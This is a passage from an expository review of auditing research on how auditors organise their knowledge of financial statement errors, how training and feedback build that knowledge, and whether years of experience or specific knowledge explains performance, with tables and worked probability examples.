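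However, auditors may not move smoothly from one way of organising errors to another. Davis (1997), in *Experience and the organization of auditors' knowledge*, compared the two schemes for the analytical procedures that auditors carry out early in an audit. Inexperienced auditors organised errors by objective, and so did managers and partners. Experienced staff and seniors showed signs of both schemes, with neither dominant. These results do not fit well with Tubbs's finding that the objective becomes more important with experience, or with Frederick and colleagues' finding that staff learn cycles first. Davis also found that experience of the specific task had little effect on how auditors organised errors until they had a great deal of it.

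### The experiment with 49 errors

Nelson and colleagues set out to show that grouping errors by audit objective, which auditors learn to do through experience, can hinder them because firms plan audits by transaction cycle. Most earlier work had concluded, with good reason, that this grouping helps. Errors grouped by objective are also grouped by cause, and one objective often calls for one kind of test. For example, an auditor checking that recorded items are real works back from the ledger to the documents, whether the items are sales or investments.

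In the free sort, the 47 auditors' groupings had an average correlation of 0.53 with a perfect sort by objective and −0.04 with a perfect sort by cycle. For 36 of the 47, the grouping was closer to objective than to cycle. The auditors then saw 49 errors on a screen for ten seconds each. The researchers told them that the errors came from a large firm's audits of medium-sized manufacturers and asked them to remember them, without mentioning frequencies. Each of the nine errors appeared between 1 and 16 times:

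| | Cycle A | Cycle B | Cycle C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective I | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Objective II | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Objective III | 4 | 8 | 16 | 28 |
| Total | 7 | 14 | 28 | 49 |

For each auditor, a computer randomly assigned real cycles and objectives to the letters and numerals. Cycle A might be sales for one auditor and investments for another.

Two conditional probabilities use the same cell of this table. Cycle A has 7 errors, and 4 of them violate objective III. Objective III has 28 errors, and 4 of them occur in cycle A. So

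P(objective III | cycle A) = 4/7 = 57%

P(cycle A | objective III) = 4/28 = 14%

After a short unrelated task to clear their memories, half the auditors, roughly, estimated probabilities of objectives given a cycle, as a planner must. The rest estimated probabilities of cycles given an objective. Everyone answered two questions, one with a correct answer of 14 per cent and one with a correct answer of 57 per cent. The average estimates were these:

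| Correct answer (%) | Objective, given the cycle (%) | Cycle, given the objective (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3 | 48.6 | 40.6 |
| 57.1 | 46.3 | 56.8 |

Auditors who started from an objective estimated the more probable event to be 16 points more likely than the less probable one, when the true gap was 43 points. Auditors who started from a cycle estimated it to be 2 points less likely, so as a group, their estimates did not reflect the errors they had seen.

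Nelson and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the search through memory. An auditor who stores errors by objective can compare cycles within objective III by looking in one group. To compare objectives within cycle A, she has to search all three groups for errors from that cycle and then compare them.

Psychologists had found that people faced with the harder search often seem to answer the reverse question instead. In this experiment, auditors who did so would give 57 per cent instead of 14, and 14 instead of 57. If about half the auditors did this, the averages for the two questions would be nearly equal, as they were. But guessing around the middle of the scale would have the same effect, so we can't tell from the averages what the auditors were doing.

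The auditors also allocated 100 hours of audit work. Those who had started from a cycle divided the hours among objectives within each cycle, and the others divided them among cycles within each objective. Both groups could set aside some hours for other errors.

| Times a category appeared | Hours per objective, within a cycle | Hours per cycle, within an objective |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 33.3 | 25.3 |
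| 14 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| 28 | 31.0 | 37.4 |

Hours rose with error frequency only when auditors divided the hours among cycles. The screen named every category, but this evidently wasn't enough of a reminder to help the other auditors retrieve the errors.

### Other explanations

A difference in how well the auditors understood objectives and cycles does not seem to explain the results. In the directed sorts that Nelson and colleagues ran at the end, the correlations with a perfect sort were 0.71 for objectives and 0.74 for cycles, a difference that chance could easily explain. Beliefs from real audits might also have affected the results, so the researchers asked 46 other auditors from the same training session, who had not seen the series, how common they thought the errors were. These auditors thought valuation errors more common than the other two kinds, and errors in investments less common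 than errors in sales or inventory. The pattern in the probability estimates remained when the researchers left out every participant whose questions involved valuation or investments.

The auditors knew the overall frequencies of cycles and objectives about equally well, but not very accurately. Objectives that appeared 7, 14 and 28 times received average estimates of 12.5, 12.8 and 18.4, and the estimates for cycles were similar. The auditors recognised the most common category, but barely distinguished one that appeared 7 times from one that appeared 14 times.

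In the frequency table, errors under the three objectives are in the ratio 1:2:4 in every cycle and in the total. Objective III, for example, accounts for four-sevenths of the errors in cycle A and four-sevenths of all 49 errors. The poor estimates are more striking because an auditor who forgot about the cycle and gave the overall share would still have been right.

The same feature limits what we can learn about planning from the experiment. One reason to ask about objectives within a cycle is that the mix of errors differs between cycles. For example, Nelson and colleagues note that validity errors are more common in sales and receivables, while completeness errors (omitted items) are more common in purchases and payments. Their table contains no such differences, so the experiment did not test whether auditors could learn them.

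The statistical evidence is also moderate. For the probability estimates, chance would produce a difference this large in the predicted direction about 4 per cent of the time, or about 8 per cent counting differences in either direction. The evidence from audit hours is stronger, since chance would produce that difference in the predicted direction only about 1 per cent of the time. The agreement between the two tasks is reassuring, although the same 47 people did both.

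The order of the tasks raises another doubt. The auditors had sorted the nine errors, mostly by objective, just before the series began, which may have led them to see each new error as an example of an objective. But if that were the whole explanation, we would expect them to have counted objectives better than cycles, and they did not.

### Reaction times give a different answer

The more serious challenge is that people sorting cards have time to decide which grouping seems sensible, and this may differ from how their memory works when they aren't thinking about it. Psychologists therefore also use priming, in which a participant sees one item and then responds as quickly as possible to another. If her memory links the two closely, seeing the first should speed up her response to the second.

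Coyne, Biggs and Rich (2010), in *Priming/Reaction-Time Evidence of the Structure of Auditors' Knowledge of Financial Statement Errors*, used a sorting task and measured reaction times. In the sorting task, both managers and staff grouped errors mainly by objective, as in earlier studies. The reaction times indicated that managers organised errors mainly by cycle and that staff had no main structure.

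An earlier study, Hansa's *An investigation of experienced auditors' knowledge structures* (1994), was inconclusive. It asked professional auditors to decide quickly whether items were examples of financial statement errors. Seeing a related item first did not make them significantly faster, whether the two items shared a cycle or a type of error. Both kinds of related item did speed up auditors more if they had more recent experience in manufacturing. Total years in auditing made no detectable difference.

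These results weaken Nelson and colleagues' explanation, but not their observation that auditors used the frequencies in one direction and not in the other. If managers store errors by cycle, planning by cycle should suit them, and the problem may be confined to less senior auditors, such as those in the 1995 experiment. Sorting may still be a better guide than reaction time to how people estimate probabilities, because sorting and estimating are both deliberate. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the findings.

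### Aids for the planner

Nelson and colleagues did not recommend reorganising audits around objectives, because planning by cycle helps auditors spot risks that differ between cycles. They suggested instead that training could make the cycle at least as prominent as the objective in the memory of experienced or novice auditors. Or a decision aid, a form or program that guides a judgment, could remind auditors of individual errors and supply a rule for combining them.

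The same three researchers pursued the second idea in *Using Decision Aids to Improve Auditors' Conditional Probability Judgments* (Bonner, Libby and Nelson, 1996). They examined which types of aid could reduce the problem among experienced auditors, using the same nine errors and ten-second presentations.

The frequency table shows why such an aid might work. The aid would list the three errors in cycle A, and an auditor planning that cycle would enter how often she had met each one. If she entered 1, 2 and 4, the aid would divide 4 by the total of 7 and report 57 per cent for objective III. She would no longer have to search across groups in memory for the cycle's errors or estimate the conditional probability herself.

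Neither can correct a poor memory for the individual frequencies. Suppose she remembers the three errors as occurring 2, 3 and 4 times, flattening the differences as the auditors' overall estimates did. The aid would then report 4/9, or 44 per cent. This misses the true figure by less than the average unaided answer to the opposite question did (49 per cent, when the truth was 14), but it still understates how much more common the most frequent error is than the others.

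### From organised memory to detected misstatements

Participants in these experiments did sorting, listing, estimation and allocation tasks. They did not examine accounts containing an error, so any effect on detection has to be inferred.

As a rough calculation for planning, if each hour of testing finds 2 per cent of the errors in its category, and errors occur in the proportions the auditors saw, the average plan that divided hours among cycles would find 68 per cent of the errors, and the average plan that divided them among objectives would find 61 per cent. Finding seven more errors in a hundred is worthwhile, but assuming a constant rate exaggerates the difference, since in practice the first hours on an account usually reveal more than the last. A small part of the difference also arises because the auditors who planned by objective set aside more hours for other errors.

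Tubbs's lists matter at a different stage, when the auditor already has a suspicious figure. Knowing more errors, and more unusual ones, should give her a better chance of considering the one that caused it. But Tubbs told his participants to think of errors and gave them 15 minutes. During an audit, she may accept an explanation from the client's staff before she thinks of another possibility. Even if she thinks of the right error, she still has to choose a test that would expose it.

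Hansa looked for a direct connection between how auditors' memories were organised and how well they performed. He found no connection with how effective their work was, but auditors who relied more on cycles than on error types finished significantly faster. This part of his study was exploratory, and his measures of memory structure had already given mixed results, so he could have missed a real connection.

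Research outside auditing gives some reason to expect a link between auditors' knowledge and their performance. Tubbs cites work by Schmidt and colleagues (1986) in which job knowledge was the strongest determinant of job performance, and experience was the strongest determinant of job knowledge. He wrote that many accounting researchers had attributed differences in auditors' behaviour to differences in knowledge, but that only two studies had reported results consistent with this explanation.

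## Which kinds of teaching and feedback produce audit knowledge

A senior auditor can check her forecast of an audit's hours against the timesheets when it ends, but she may never find out whether she was right to judge a client's controls reliable. Davis and Solomon (1989), in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, observed that researchers had mostly studied judgments that nobody can check promptly. They argued that for such judgments, years of experience are a "suspect" stand-in for expertise, by which they meant performing the task well.

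They drew on the psychologist John Anderson's model of how people acquire skills. Beginners learn facts and rules and apply them slowly, using general methods such as analogy or trial and error. Practice with feedback exposes their misunderstandings, and they build faster procedures for the particular task. Without feedback, they are unlikely to get beyond the slow stage, however often they repeat the task.

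### What auditors hear about their own judgments

Davis and Solomon listed sources of feedback on an audit and when each arrives. Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are also a source of feedback, though they were not on the list.

| Source | When it arrives | What an auditor can learn | What she cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later tests on the same audit | During the audit | Whether the accounts contain errors she did not expect | Whether there are errors the tests missed |
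| Notes from the team's reviewers | During the audit | Whether her work meets the firm's and the profession's standards | Whether her conclusion was true |
| Review by a partner from outside the team | Near the end | Whether the file supports the main judgments | Whether those judgments were true |
| Review of finished audits, by the firm or its peers | One to two years later | Whether the work met the standards | Usually anything about audits that nobody selected |
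| Restatement | Often years later, if ever | That the published accounts were wrong, and how | Whether other accounts were wrong too |
| Lawsuit | More than two years later | What went wrong on one audit | How her other audits turned out |

An auditor learns from the reviews whether she followed a proper process. Davis and Solomon expected people who mostly get this kind of feedback to become good at making judgments they can defend. Firms need that skill, but a wrong conclusion can pass every review if it is well documented.

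Later tests are the quickest way to learn the true state of the accounts, but they can be circular, like the counts of errors in audit files. In Davis and Solomon's example, an auditor decides that the controls are strong, so she cuts back the detailed tests and relies on analytical procedures, which are less likely to reveal an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she wrongly trusts the controls on ten audits. Detailed tests would have exposed the errors on eight of them, but analytical procedures expose them on only three. On the other seven, trusting the controls seems to her to have worked. Davis and Solomon thought that many auditors would not connect the error with their earlier judgment even on the three audits where it was found.

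Auditors who get a favourable result may also pay too little attention to how weak the test was. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* (2004) proposes this as a possible reason why auditors sometimes trust weak evidence too much, and cites highly publicised frauds as evidence that they do.

Davis and Solomon doubted that competition would solve the problem by penalizing firms that keep poor judges. Competition probably guarantees some minimum of competence, but firms also promote people who attract clients or who reach defensible judgments quickly. Davis and Solomon accepted experience as a reasonable measure of expertise in tasks with plenty of feedback, such as keeping clients. They also noted that some people become respected technical specialists even though feedback is scarce, and left open how this happens.

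Auditors could also learn from their own mistakes if they talked about them. Gold, Wallage and van Dyck (2016), in *Learning from Errors*, interviewed 24 Dutch auditors of different ranks and firm types. The auditors recognised the value of openness but rarely practised it, largely because they feared blame. Mistakes that do no harm are especially easy to ignore. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor overlooks a piece of evidence because the manual is unclear, and someone later checks the evidence and finds no misstatement. If that person doesn't tell the team, the manual stays unclear, and the next piece of evidence someone overlooks may contain a serious misstatement. The findings are preliminary and the sample is small, but the problem is plausible in any firm where the people who review an auditor's work also influence that auditor's promotion.

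Some international firms have tried giving auditors feedback on their character. *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback* (Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey) describes how these firms give staff their scores on a scepticism questionnaire and prompt those with low scores to be more sceptical. The score may encourage an auditor to ask more questions, but she cannot learn from it which of her judgments were wrong.

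### Rules, practice and feedback in ratio analysis

If auditing itself supplies so little feedback, firms need to know which kinds of feedback are worth paying for. In *The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge*, Bonner and Walker (1994) noted that most researchers had studied what auditors know at a given career stage, not which kind of teaching or experience had given them that knowledge. They compared several combinations of instruction, practice and feedback for one task, the use of financial ratios to plan an audit.

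Stuart (2004), in *The Impact of Immediate Feedback on Student Performance*, built her own experiment on theirs and describes the task. Participants compare the client's ratios with the values an auditor would expect and look for an error that could explain every difference. Both experiments used the same four ratios, with expected values typical of a manufacturer:

- current ratio = current assets / current liabilities = 2.5
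- inventory turnover = cost of sales / closing inventory = 4.4
- receivables turnover = sales / closing receivables = 5.5
- gross margin ratio = (sales − cost of sales) / sales = 0.4

In one of Stuart's practice problems, the current ratio was too high, receivables turnover was too low, and the other two ratios were as expected. Participants chose among four errors, which would have these effects:

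| Possible error | Current ratio | Inventory turnover | Receivables turnover | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many items on sales invoices, with inventory correct | Up | Same | Down | Up |
| Sales and their cost recorded before the goods shipped | Up | Up | Down | Same |
| Bad debts not written off | Up | Same | Down | Same |
| Payments to suppliers recorded twice | Up | Same | Same | Same |

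Only the bad debts fit. All four errors raise the current ratio and three of them lower receivables turnover, so a participant can decide among those three only by also asking why the other two ratios did not change.

Bonner and Walker distinguished two kinds of rule that a teacher might give beforehand. How-to rules give the steps to take. For receivables turnover, the steps might be to divide sales by closing receivables, compare the result with last year's, and investigate a large difference. Understanding rules explain why a ratio moves. For the same ratio, one might be that an error that adds to receivables but not to sales lowers the ratio, because the denominator grows while the numerator stays the same.

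They also distinguished two kinds of feedback. With outcome feedback, participants learn only the right answer, in this case that the company failed to write off bad debts. With explanatory feedback, they also learn why this is the answer, which is that the unpaid debts inflate receivables but don't affect sales, cost of sales or inventory.

Whether participants gained knowledge depended on the combination:

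| Instruction | No practice | Practice, no feedback | Practice, outcome feedback | Practice, explanatory feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to rules | No gain | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| Understanding rules | No gain | No gain | Gain | Gain |

The difference under outcome feedback probably arises because people who understand the ratios can work out the explanation themselves once they know the answer. Someone who knows only the steps can do little more than memorise that a high current ratio and low receivables turnover went with bad debts. This may mislead her the next time she sees that pattern, because recording sales too early can also produce it.

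More able participants learned more, and those who knew more did better at ratio analysis. Sorting and listing experiments could only suggest such a link between auditors' knowledge and their performance.

Explanatory feedback takes longer and needs more experienced staff, and under time pressure it may be wrong or never be given. Teaching understanding rules beforehand could save a firm money, because a trainee could then learn from a senior's brief correction, such as "no, it was the bad debts". But Bonner and Walker noted that firms and universities mostly taught how-to rules for ratio analysis. If the experiment is a guide, a trainee taught this way would learn nothing from the brief correction.

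Stuart tested explanatory feedback on 85 second-year accounting students in Singapore, where teachers rarely gave feedback before the final examination. She randomly assigned the students to three groups. Two groups had an hour of training with five practice problems, and one of these groups heard the answer and the reason for it after each problem. The third group had no training. All the students then tried to find errors that Stuart had planted in new materials.

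| Group | Multiple choice (out of 4) | Trend analysis (out of 4) | Open ratio problem (out of 4) | Total (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, practice and explanatory feedback | 2.74 | 2.17 | 1.54 | 6.45 |
| Training and practice only | 2.14 | 1.52 | 0.74 | 4.40 |
| No training | 2.21 | 1.79 | 1.07 | 5.07 |

The students who practised without feedback scored lower than those who had no training at all, though chance could explain that gap. Stuart suggests that repeating a task they didn't know how to do may have frustrated them. The feedback group scored higher overall than the other two groups, and the test used different errors from the practice problems, so these students had learned more than a list of answers. However, they took the test straight after training and still scored only a little over half the marks. Stuart left outcome feedback out of her experiment, so it cannot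 confirm Bonner and Walker's cheaper combination.

### Categories before cases

Unlike ratio analysis, error frequencies have to be learned from cases, and auditors see many cases before they know transaction cycles and audit objectives well. Bonner and colleagues studied in 1997 whether teaching these categories first would help auditors learn from the cases.

They had some reason to think so, because Barsalou and Ross (1986) had found that people keep track of how many birds or fruits they have seen on a list without training. People do the same for round or red things only if someone has taught them to group things that way. But audit students have to learn what a validity error is, while everyone already knows what "red" means.

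The participants were 65 accounting students, 29 undergraduates and 36 studying for an MBA. They knew enough bookkeeping to understand the errors, but they had not studied the categories. A computer taught each student either the three cycles or the three objectives, and explained why each of the nine errors in the study belonged in its category. The students then answered 18 multiple-choice questions and were given the reason after each answer. They repeated the questions up to four times, stopping once they made no more than one mistake. Finally, they had to recall the errors in each category. The session took 33 minutes on average.

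Before the teaching, the students' sorting of the errors correlated on average 0.31 with the correct cycles and 0.37 with the correct objectives. Afterwards every student sorted them perfectly, and a day or two later all but one could still do so.

The students then saw a series of 49 errors like the one the experienced auditors saw in the 1995 experiment. Afterwards they estimated how often each cycle and each objective had appeared, including the set of categories they had not been taught.

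| Times a category appeared | Estimate, taught categories | Estimate, untaught categories |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| 14 | 13.4 | 14.2 |
| 28 | 19.2 | 15.5 |

Bonner and colleagues compared each student's ranking of the three categories with the true order. The average correlation was 0.54 for taught categories and 0.18 for untaught ones. On the usual formula, a ranking with two neighbouring categories swapped scores 0.5, and random rankings average zero. So the students had a rough idea of the order if they had learned the categories first, and very little idea otherwise.

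The students' absolute estimates were still poor, but the experienced auditors in 1995 had done no better. The students' estimates for taught categories rose only a third as fast as the true numbers, and most of the rise was between 14 and 28. About half an hour of teaching seems to have brought the students close to the auditors' level, though the comparison is loose because the two groups did different tasks before estimating.

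Bonner and colleagues then tested whether explaining the categories later would have been enough. They gave every student the definitions and a list of which errors belonged in which category, with reasons, and asked for the estimates again. The average correlation was now 0.48 for the categories the students had learned at the start and 0.25 for the others. The gap was smaller than before, but chance could easily have produced the change. The students seem to have stored the errors in a way that later explanations could not easily correct.

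This is the experiment's most interesting result and also the most open to doubt. The early teaching consisted of explanations, repeated questions and recall exercises, while the later explanation was a list to read. The students may therefore have known the second set of categories less well, regardless of when they were taught it. Bonner and colleagues considered this unlikely because the later screens showed directly which error belonged in which category. A more convincing test would give some students the full half-hour of exercises after they had seen the errors.

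If the result is right, it limits how much a decision aid can help. An aid that lists the errors in each cycle gives auditors the categories after they have seen the cases, much as the later explanation did. Bonner and colleagues therefore expected that, even with such an aid, auditors would estimate frequencies better if they had learned the categories first.

Evidence from real auditors offers some support. Stuart reports that Bonner and Pennington (1991) found that experts perform best on the tasks they were taught early, normally before they first did them. But firms and universities may choose mainly easily taught tasks for early instruction, and these may also be easier to do well.

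### Knowing a frequency and using it

The students also divided 100 hours of audit work among the three cycles, and another 100 among the three objectives, aiming to find as many errors as possible. Half did this before being asked about frequencies.

| Times a category appeared | Taught, estimates first | Untaught, estimates first | Taught, hours first | Untaught, hours first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
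| 7 | 28.4 | 31.3 | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| 14 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 30.6 |
| 28 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 35.2 | 31.8 |

Overall, the hours followed the true frequencies more closely for taught categories, but the effect was weaker than it was for the estimates. Chance would produce a difference this large in the predicted direction about 3 per cent of the time. Students who had first estimated the frequencies gave more hours to the more common categories. Those who planned first gave the most hours to the rarest category, and Bonner and colleagues saw no obvious reason for this. The researchers suggest that many of these students didn't realise the frequencies mattered until someone asked about them. A firm might get better plans by having auditors write down how common each kind of error is before allocating hours.

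Bonner and colleagues were less comfortable applying the planning results to practice than the estimates. Students were suitable for testing what happens when people lack categories, but experienced auditors know other things that affect a plan, such as which tests work well. Newly hired auditors may also know more of the categories than these students did, and so benefit less from the teaching. Errors on real audits are more vivid than single sentences on a screen, but each has its own peculiarities, so auditors may find it harder to see that two errors belong to the same category.

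### Reasons without a teacher

Explanatory feedback requires someone who knows the reason and has time to give it. Earley (2001), in *Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing*, tested an alternative called self-explanation, in which learners explain to themselves why a judgment is reasonable. Novice auditors assessed real estate valuations. Self-explanation and explanatory feedback each improved their knowledge of how to do this, and the two together helped more than either alone. The benefit of self-explanation depended mainly on how well the learner reasoned.

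That dependence is a weakness, because a trainee who explains a wrong answer to herself may only become more convinced of it. Earley (2003), in *A Note on The Use of Self-explanation as a Training Tool*, therefore varied whether auditors learned the right answer before or after they explained. The auditors were learning to judge the discount rates that clients use to convert a building's future income into a present value. A building that earns $1 million a year indefinitely is worth $12.5 million at 8 per cent but only $10 million at 10 per cent. Auditors who explained before they knew the answer reasoned less well and so performed worse.

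So outcome feedback can help people who have to find a reason for the answer, even though it did not help Bonner and Walker's participants who had learned only how-to rules. In both cases, learners seem to need some way to work out why an answer was wrong.

New accountants often learn a task from a worked example, such as last year's workpapers or a completed spreadsheet. Wynder and Luckett (1999), in *The effects of understanding rules and a worked example*, found that a worked example improved people's performance by giving them shortcuts for that particular task, but didn't improve their knowledge of the procedure. Understanding rules improved performance by increasing knowledge, and combining them with the example produced the best performance, even with little practice and no feedback.

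So when an audit repeats the same tests every year, a trainee who follows last year's file may produce good workpapers without knowing why the tests work. Her reviewer will see nothing wrong until the client changes its system or someone notices that last year's test was unsuitable too.

By contrast, Dillard-Eggers and Roberts (2010), in *An efficient method for acquiring auditing procedural knowledge*, found that people could learn to identify the causes of unusual ratios just by studying worked examples, without practice or feedback. The effect depended on how much factual knowledge they started with. The two experiments give conflicting evidence on whether examples can teach more than shortcuts. This may be because some examples show the reasoning and others show only the finished calculation, which would also explain why adding rules or explanations helps.

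*The effectiveness of alternative training techniques on analytical procedures performance* (Moreno, Bhattacharjee and Brandon, 2007) compared seven groups of auditors. One group had no training, and the others had outcome feedback, a worked example, problem solving, self-explanation, or self-explanation combined with either a worked example or problem solving. The two groups with combined training performed better than the others. Only they did well at both proposing explanations for an unusual figure and evaluating them.

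Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015), in *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, trained junior auditors in metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. One group learned to generate many explanations for unusual evidence, another learned to generate them and then eliminate those that could not be right, and a third served as a comparison. Training in generating explanations increased both their number and their quality. Adding the elimination step improved the explanations further and made the auditors more likely to choose the correct one. This two-step training might also help auditors who cling to their first guess, because they would have to write down other explanations before judging any of them.

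Auditors seem to learn little from exposure to errors unless they have categories for them and know, or can work out, what caused them. Firms can teach both the categories and the causes before trainees start work on audits, when teaching costs least. But exercises have limits. Gold and colleagues cite research in which people learned relatively little from hypothetical mistakes, perhaps because nothing was at stake. A mistake on a real audit may teach more, if the senior who finds it has time to explain it and doesn't just correct the workpaper.

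## Whether years of service or specific knowledge explains performance

Auditors with equal years of service can know very different things, because what they learn depends on their training and the cases they encounter. Early researchers nevertheless used years of service to measure skill, and often found that experienced auditors judged no better than novices.

### Why the early studies found no difference

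Ashton and Brown (1980) had auditors with one, two, and three or more years of experience judge the quality of a company's payroll controls. They found no significant correlation between experience and several measures of performance. Hamilton and Wright (1982) got similar results when they compared auditors with less than three years of experience to those with more.

Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, argued that these tasks had hidden any benefit of experience. In the payroll study, auditors at every level gave most weight to separation of duties, the principle that no one person should control every step of a transaction. Courses and firms teach this principle early, so an auditor with one year's experience already knew most of what the task required. When Abdolmohammadi (1989) asked partners and managers how much experience various control tasks needed, their average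 answers ranged from 1.3 to 2.9 years.

The researchers had also done part of the auditors' job by choosing the facts about the controls and stating what each control was like, so the auditors only had to weigh and combine these facts. On a real audit, someone first has to decide what to look at, and research in other fields suggested that novices have the most trouble with this step.

Bonner was just as critical of some studies that did find a benefit from experience. Moriarity (1979) found that experienced auditors predicted bankruptcies better than students did, but the auditors may have been more able to begin with. To check for this, Butt (1988) also asked auditors how often ordinary words had appeared. Experienced auditors judged the relative frequency of accounting errors better than inexperienced ones, but did no better with words. So a better general memory for frequencies probably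 does not explain the difference, though the experienced auditors might still have been better at every audit task.

In *Configural Information Processing in Audit Evidence Evaluation*, Brown and Solomon (1989) made a similar complaint about earlier studies that had concluded auditors weigh each piece of evidence without regard to the others. They thought the tasks in those studies had given auditors no reason to do otherwise.

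Brown and Solomon gave 95 audit seniors a case about receivables in which two tests could substitute for each other. An auditor could either write to customers or check sales documents and later payments. If, to use invented numbers, the risk of misstatement is 60 per cent with neither test, 25 per cent with either one and 20 per cent with both, a test removes 35 points of risk on its own but only 5 if the auditor has already done the other. Brown and Solomon found that many of the seniors did judge the evidence in combination. All the seniors had three to four years' experience, so we can't tell whether they had learned this on the job.

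The word "experienced" had no fixed meaning. Davis and Solomon noted that it could refer to anyone employed by an audit firm, anyone with more than three years' service, or only partners. They did not expect partners to document controls better than seniors, and thought partners might do worse, having forgotten how. If skill at a task rises for some years and then falls, a researcher who looks for a steady increase may find no effect of experience.

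Another popular explanation was that experience helps mainly with complex tasks. Bonner (1994), in *A Model of the Effects of Audit Task Complexity*, pointed out that the tasks and the auditors in these studies had also differed in other ways. She reanalysed studies of ratio analysis and of judgments about whether a company could stay in business. Performance was worse where complexity was high relative to the auditors' skill, but in ratio analysis, skill alone accounted for this.

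### A prediction from what each group knew

Frederick and Libby (1986) used what each group of auditors knew to predict where their judgments would differ. According to Bonner, they told auditors about a weakness in a company's controls and asked how probable certain errors were, separately and together. They expected experienced auditors to know which errors a weakness tends to produce, and so to find a pair of errors especially plausible when the pair fitted the weakness.

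The experienced auditors judged the pair of errors more probable than either error alone, while the inexperienced auditors judged it more probable than only one of them. The same difference appeared when the researchers changed only the control weakness. This is good evidence that the experienced auditors were using specific knowledge, because greater general ability would not obviously produce this pattern.

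It is not evidence that the knowledge made them more accurate. Two events can never be more probable together than either is separately:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If there is a 20 per cent chance that sales are overstated, there can't be a 25 per cent chance that sales and receivables are both overstated. Both groups broke this rule, and the experienced auditors did so more often.

The experienced auditors may have had a good reason for their answer. Each bookkeeping entry affects at least two accounts, so they could have taken "sales are overstated" to mean that only sales are overstated, which would be unusual. If so, the pair could really be more probable. Whether or not the auditors read the question this way, Frederick and Libby had shown that researchers could predict an effect of experience by asking what auditors learn from it.

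### Choosing evidence and weighing it

Bonner's experiments used two tasks from audit planning. One was assessing control risk, the risk that a company's controls fail to prevent or detect a material error. The other was assessing analytical procedure risk, the risk that the auditor's analytical procedures fail to detect a material error that the controls missed.

Staff auditors with about two years' experience had training and practice in assessing controls, but little or none in assessing analytical procedure risk. Managers had done plenty of both kinds of assessment. If managers were simply more able, they should outperform staff by about the same amount in both tasks, but if specific knowledge mattered, their lead should be larger in the analytical task.

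The first experiment tested whether auditors knew which evidence was relevant. Bonner recruited 38 staff auditors and 28 managers from two national firms and randomly assigned each to one of the tasks. Each auditor saw a list of 16 factors, eight of them relevant, and marked those they thought were relevant. For control risk over sales, a relevant factor was whether someone independent accounted for the serial order of bills, and an irrelevant one was whether sales were seasonal. For analytical procedure risk, the relevant factors included the number of independent sources behind the expected figure, and the irrelevant ones included sample size.

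An auditor's score was the number of relevant factors she marked minus the number of irrelevant ones. Marking everything therefore scored zero, and a perfect answer scored eight.

With the two firms combined, managers' lead over staff was not reliably larger on the analytical procedure risk task than on the control risk task. At one firm, managers scored higher than staff on analytical procedure risk and about the same on control risk, as Bonner had predicted. At the other, managers did not reliably outperform staff on either task. These managers recognised the relevant factors as well as the first firm's managers did, but accepted many more irrelevant ones.

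Bonner found a likely reason in the firms' manuals. The firm with the more knowledgeable managers used a form for assessing analytical procedure risk that included extensive instructions on which factors mattered. The other firm had no form and gave less guidance. If this explains the difference, managers learned little from several years of service about which factors to ignore unless their firm told them. Hollingsworth's result in *Validating Auditors Assumptions* is compatible with this. Among 96 auditors with roughly two to nineteen years' experience, formal training had a significant effect on the quality of their performance, while on-the-job training did not.

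The evidence for the form is weak. Bonner chose similar firms, and splitting 28 managers between two firms and two tasks left about seven in each group. She also took the relevant factors from professional sources, such as a firm's audit guide and a textbook, and experienced auditors confirmed them in pilot tests. So managers whose firm taught similar guidance had an advantage on that test, whether or not the guidance was the best way to judge the risk.

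The second experiment examined how auditors weigh evidence. Another 41 staff auditors and 23 managers each rated the risk in 16 cases. Every case gave the same five relevant factors, each set at high or low. Bonner compared each auditor's ratings across the cases to estimate how much weight the auditor gave each factor.

Nobody knew the correct weights, so she measured how far pairs of auditors agreed. Two auditors can give different ratings because they weight the factors differently or because one of them is erratic. Bonner separated these causes with a formula from psychology:

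*r* = *G* × *R*₁ × *R*₂ + *C* × √(1 − *R*₁²) × √(1 − *R*₂²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two auditors' ratings, and *G* measures how similarly they weight the factors. *R*₁ and *R*₂ measure how consistently each auditor applies his or her own weights. *C* covers any agreement that the weights do not capture. The averages were these:

| Auditors and task | Agreement in ratings (*r*) | Agreement in weights (*G*) | Consistency (*R*) |
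|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, analytical procedure risk | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Staff, analytical procedure risk | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Managers, control risk | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Staff, control risk | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

For two managers with average values on the analytical task, the main part of the formula gives 0.74 × 0.93 × 0.93, or 0.64, and the rest of the formula changes this by less than 0.01. Staff auditors were nearly as consistent as managers. They disagreed with each other mostly because they weighted the factors differently, especially on the task they had rarely done.

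Managers led in both tasks, but their lead in agreement on weights was larger for analytical procedure risk (0.54) than for control risk (0.27). Bonner reported that a gap this large between the tasks would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time. That figure is probably too low, because her test treated 521 pairs of auditors as separate observations although they came from only 64 people. Each person appeared in many pairs, so one unusual auditor could lower the agreement in ten or twenty of them.

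Bonner also asked auditors to rank the factors by importance, and here managers agreed with each other no more than staff did. She thought this might be because people often can't say accurately how much weight they give each factor. If so, a junior who asks a manager to explain a judgment may get a misleading answer.

### Knowledge and ability compared with years

In both experiments Bonner used rank as a sign of what auditors knew. She and Barry Lewis then measured knowledge directly in *Determinants of Auditor Expertise* (1990). They gave auditors several audit tasks and measured their general auditing knowledge, specialised knowledge, knowledge of business and problem-solving ability. They compared how well these measures and a simple measure of audit experience explained performance.

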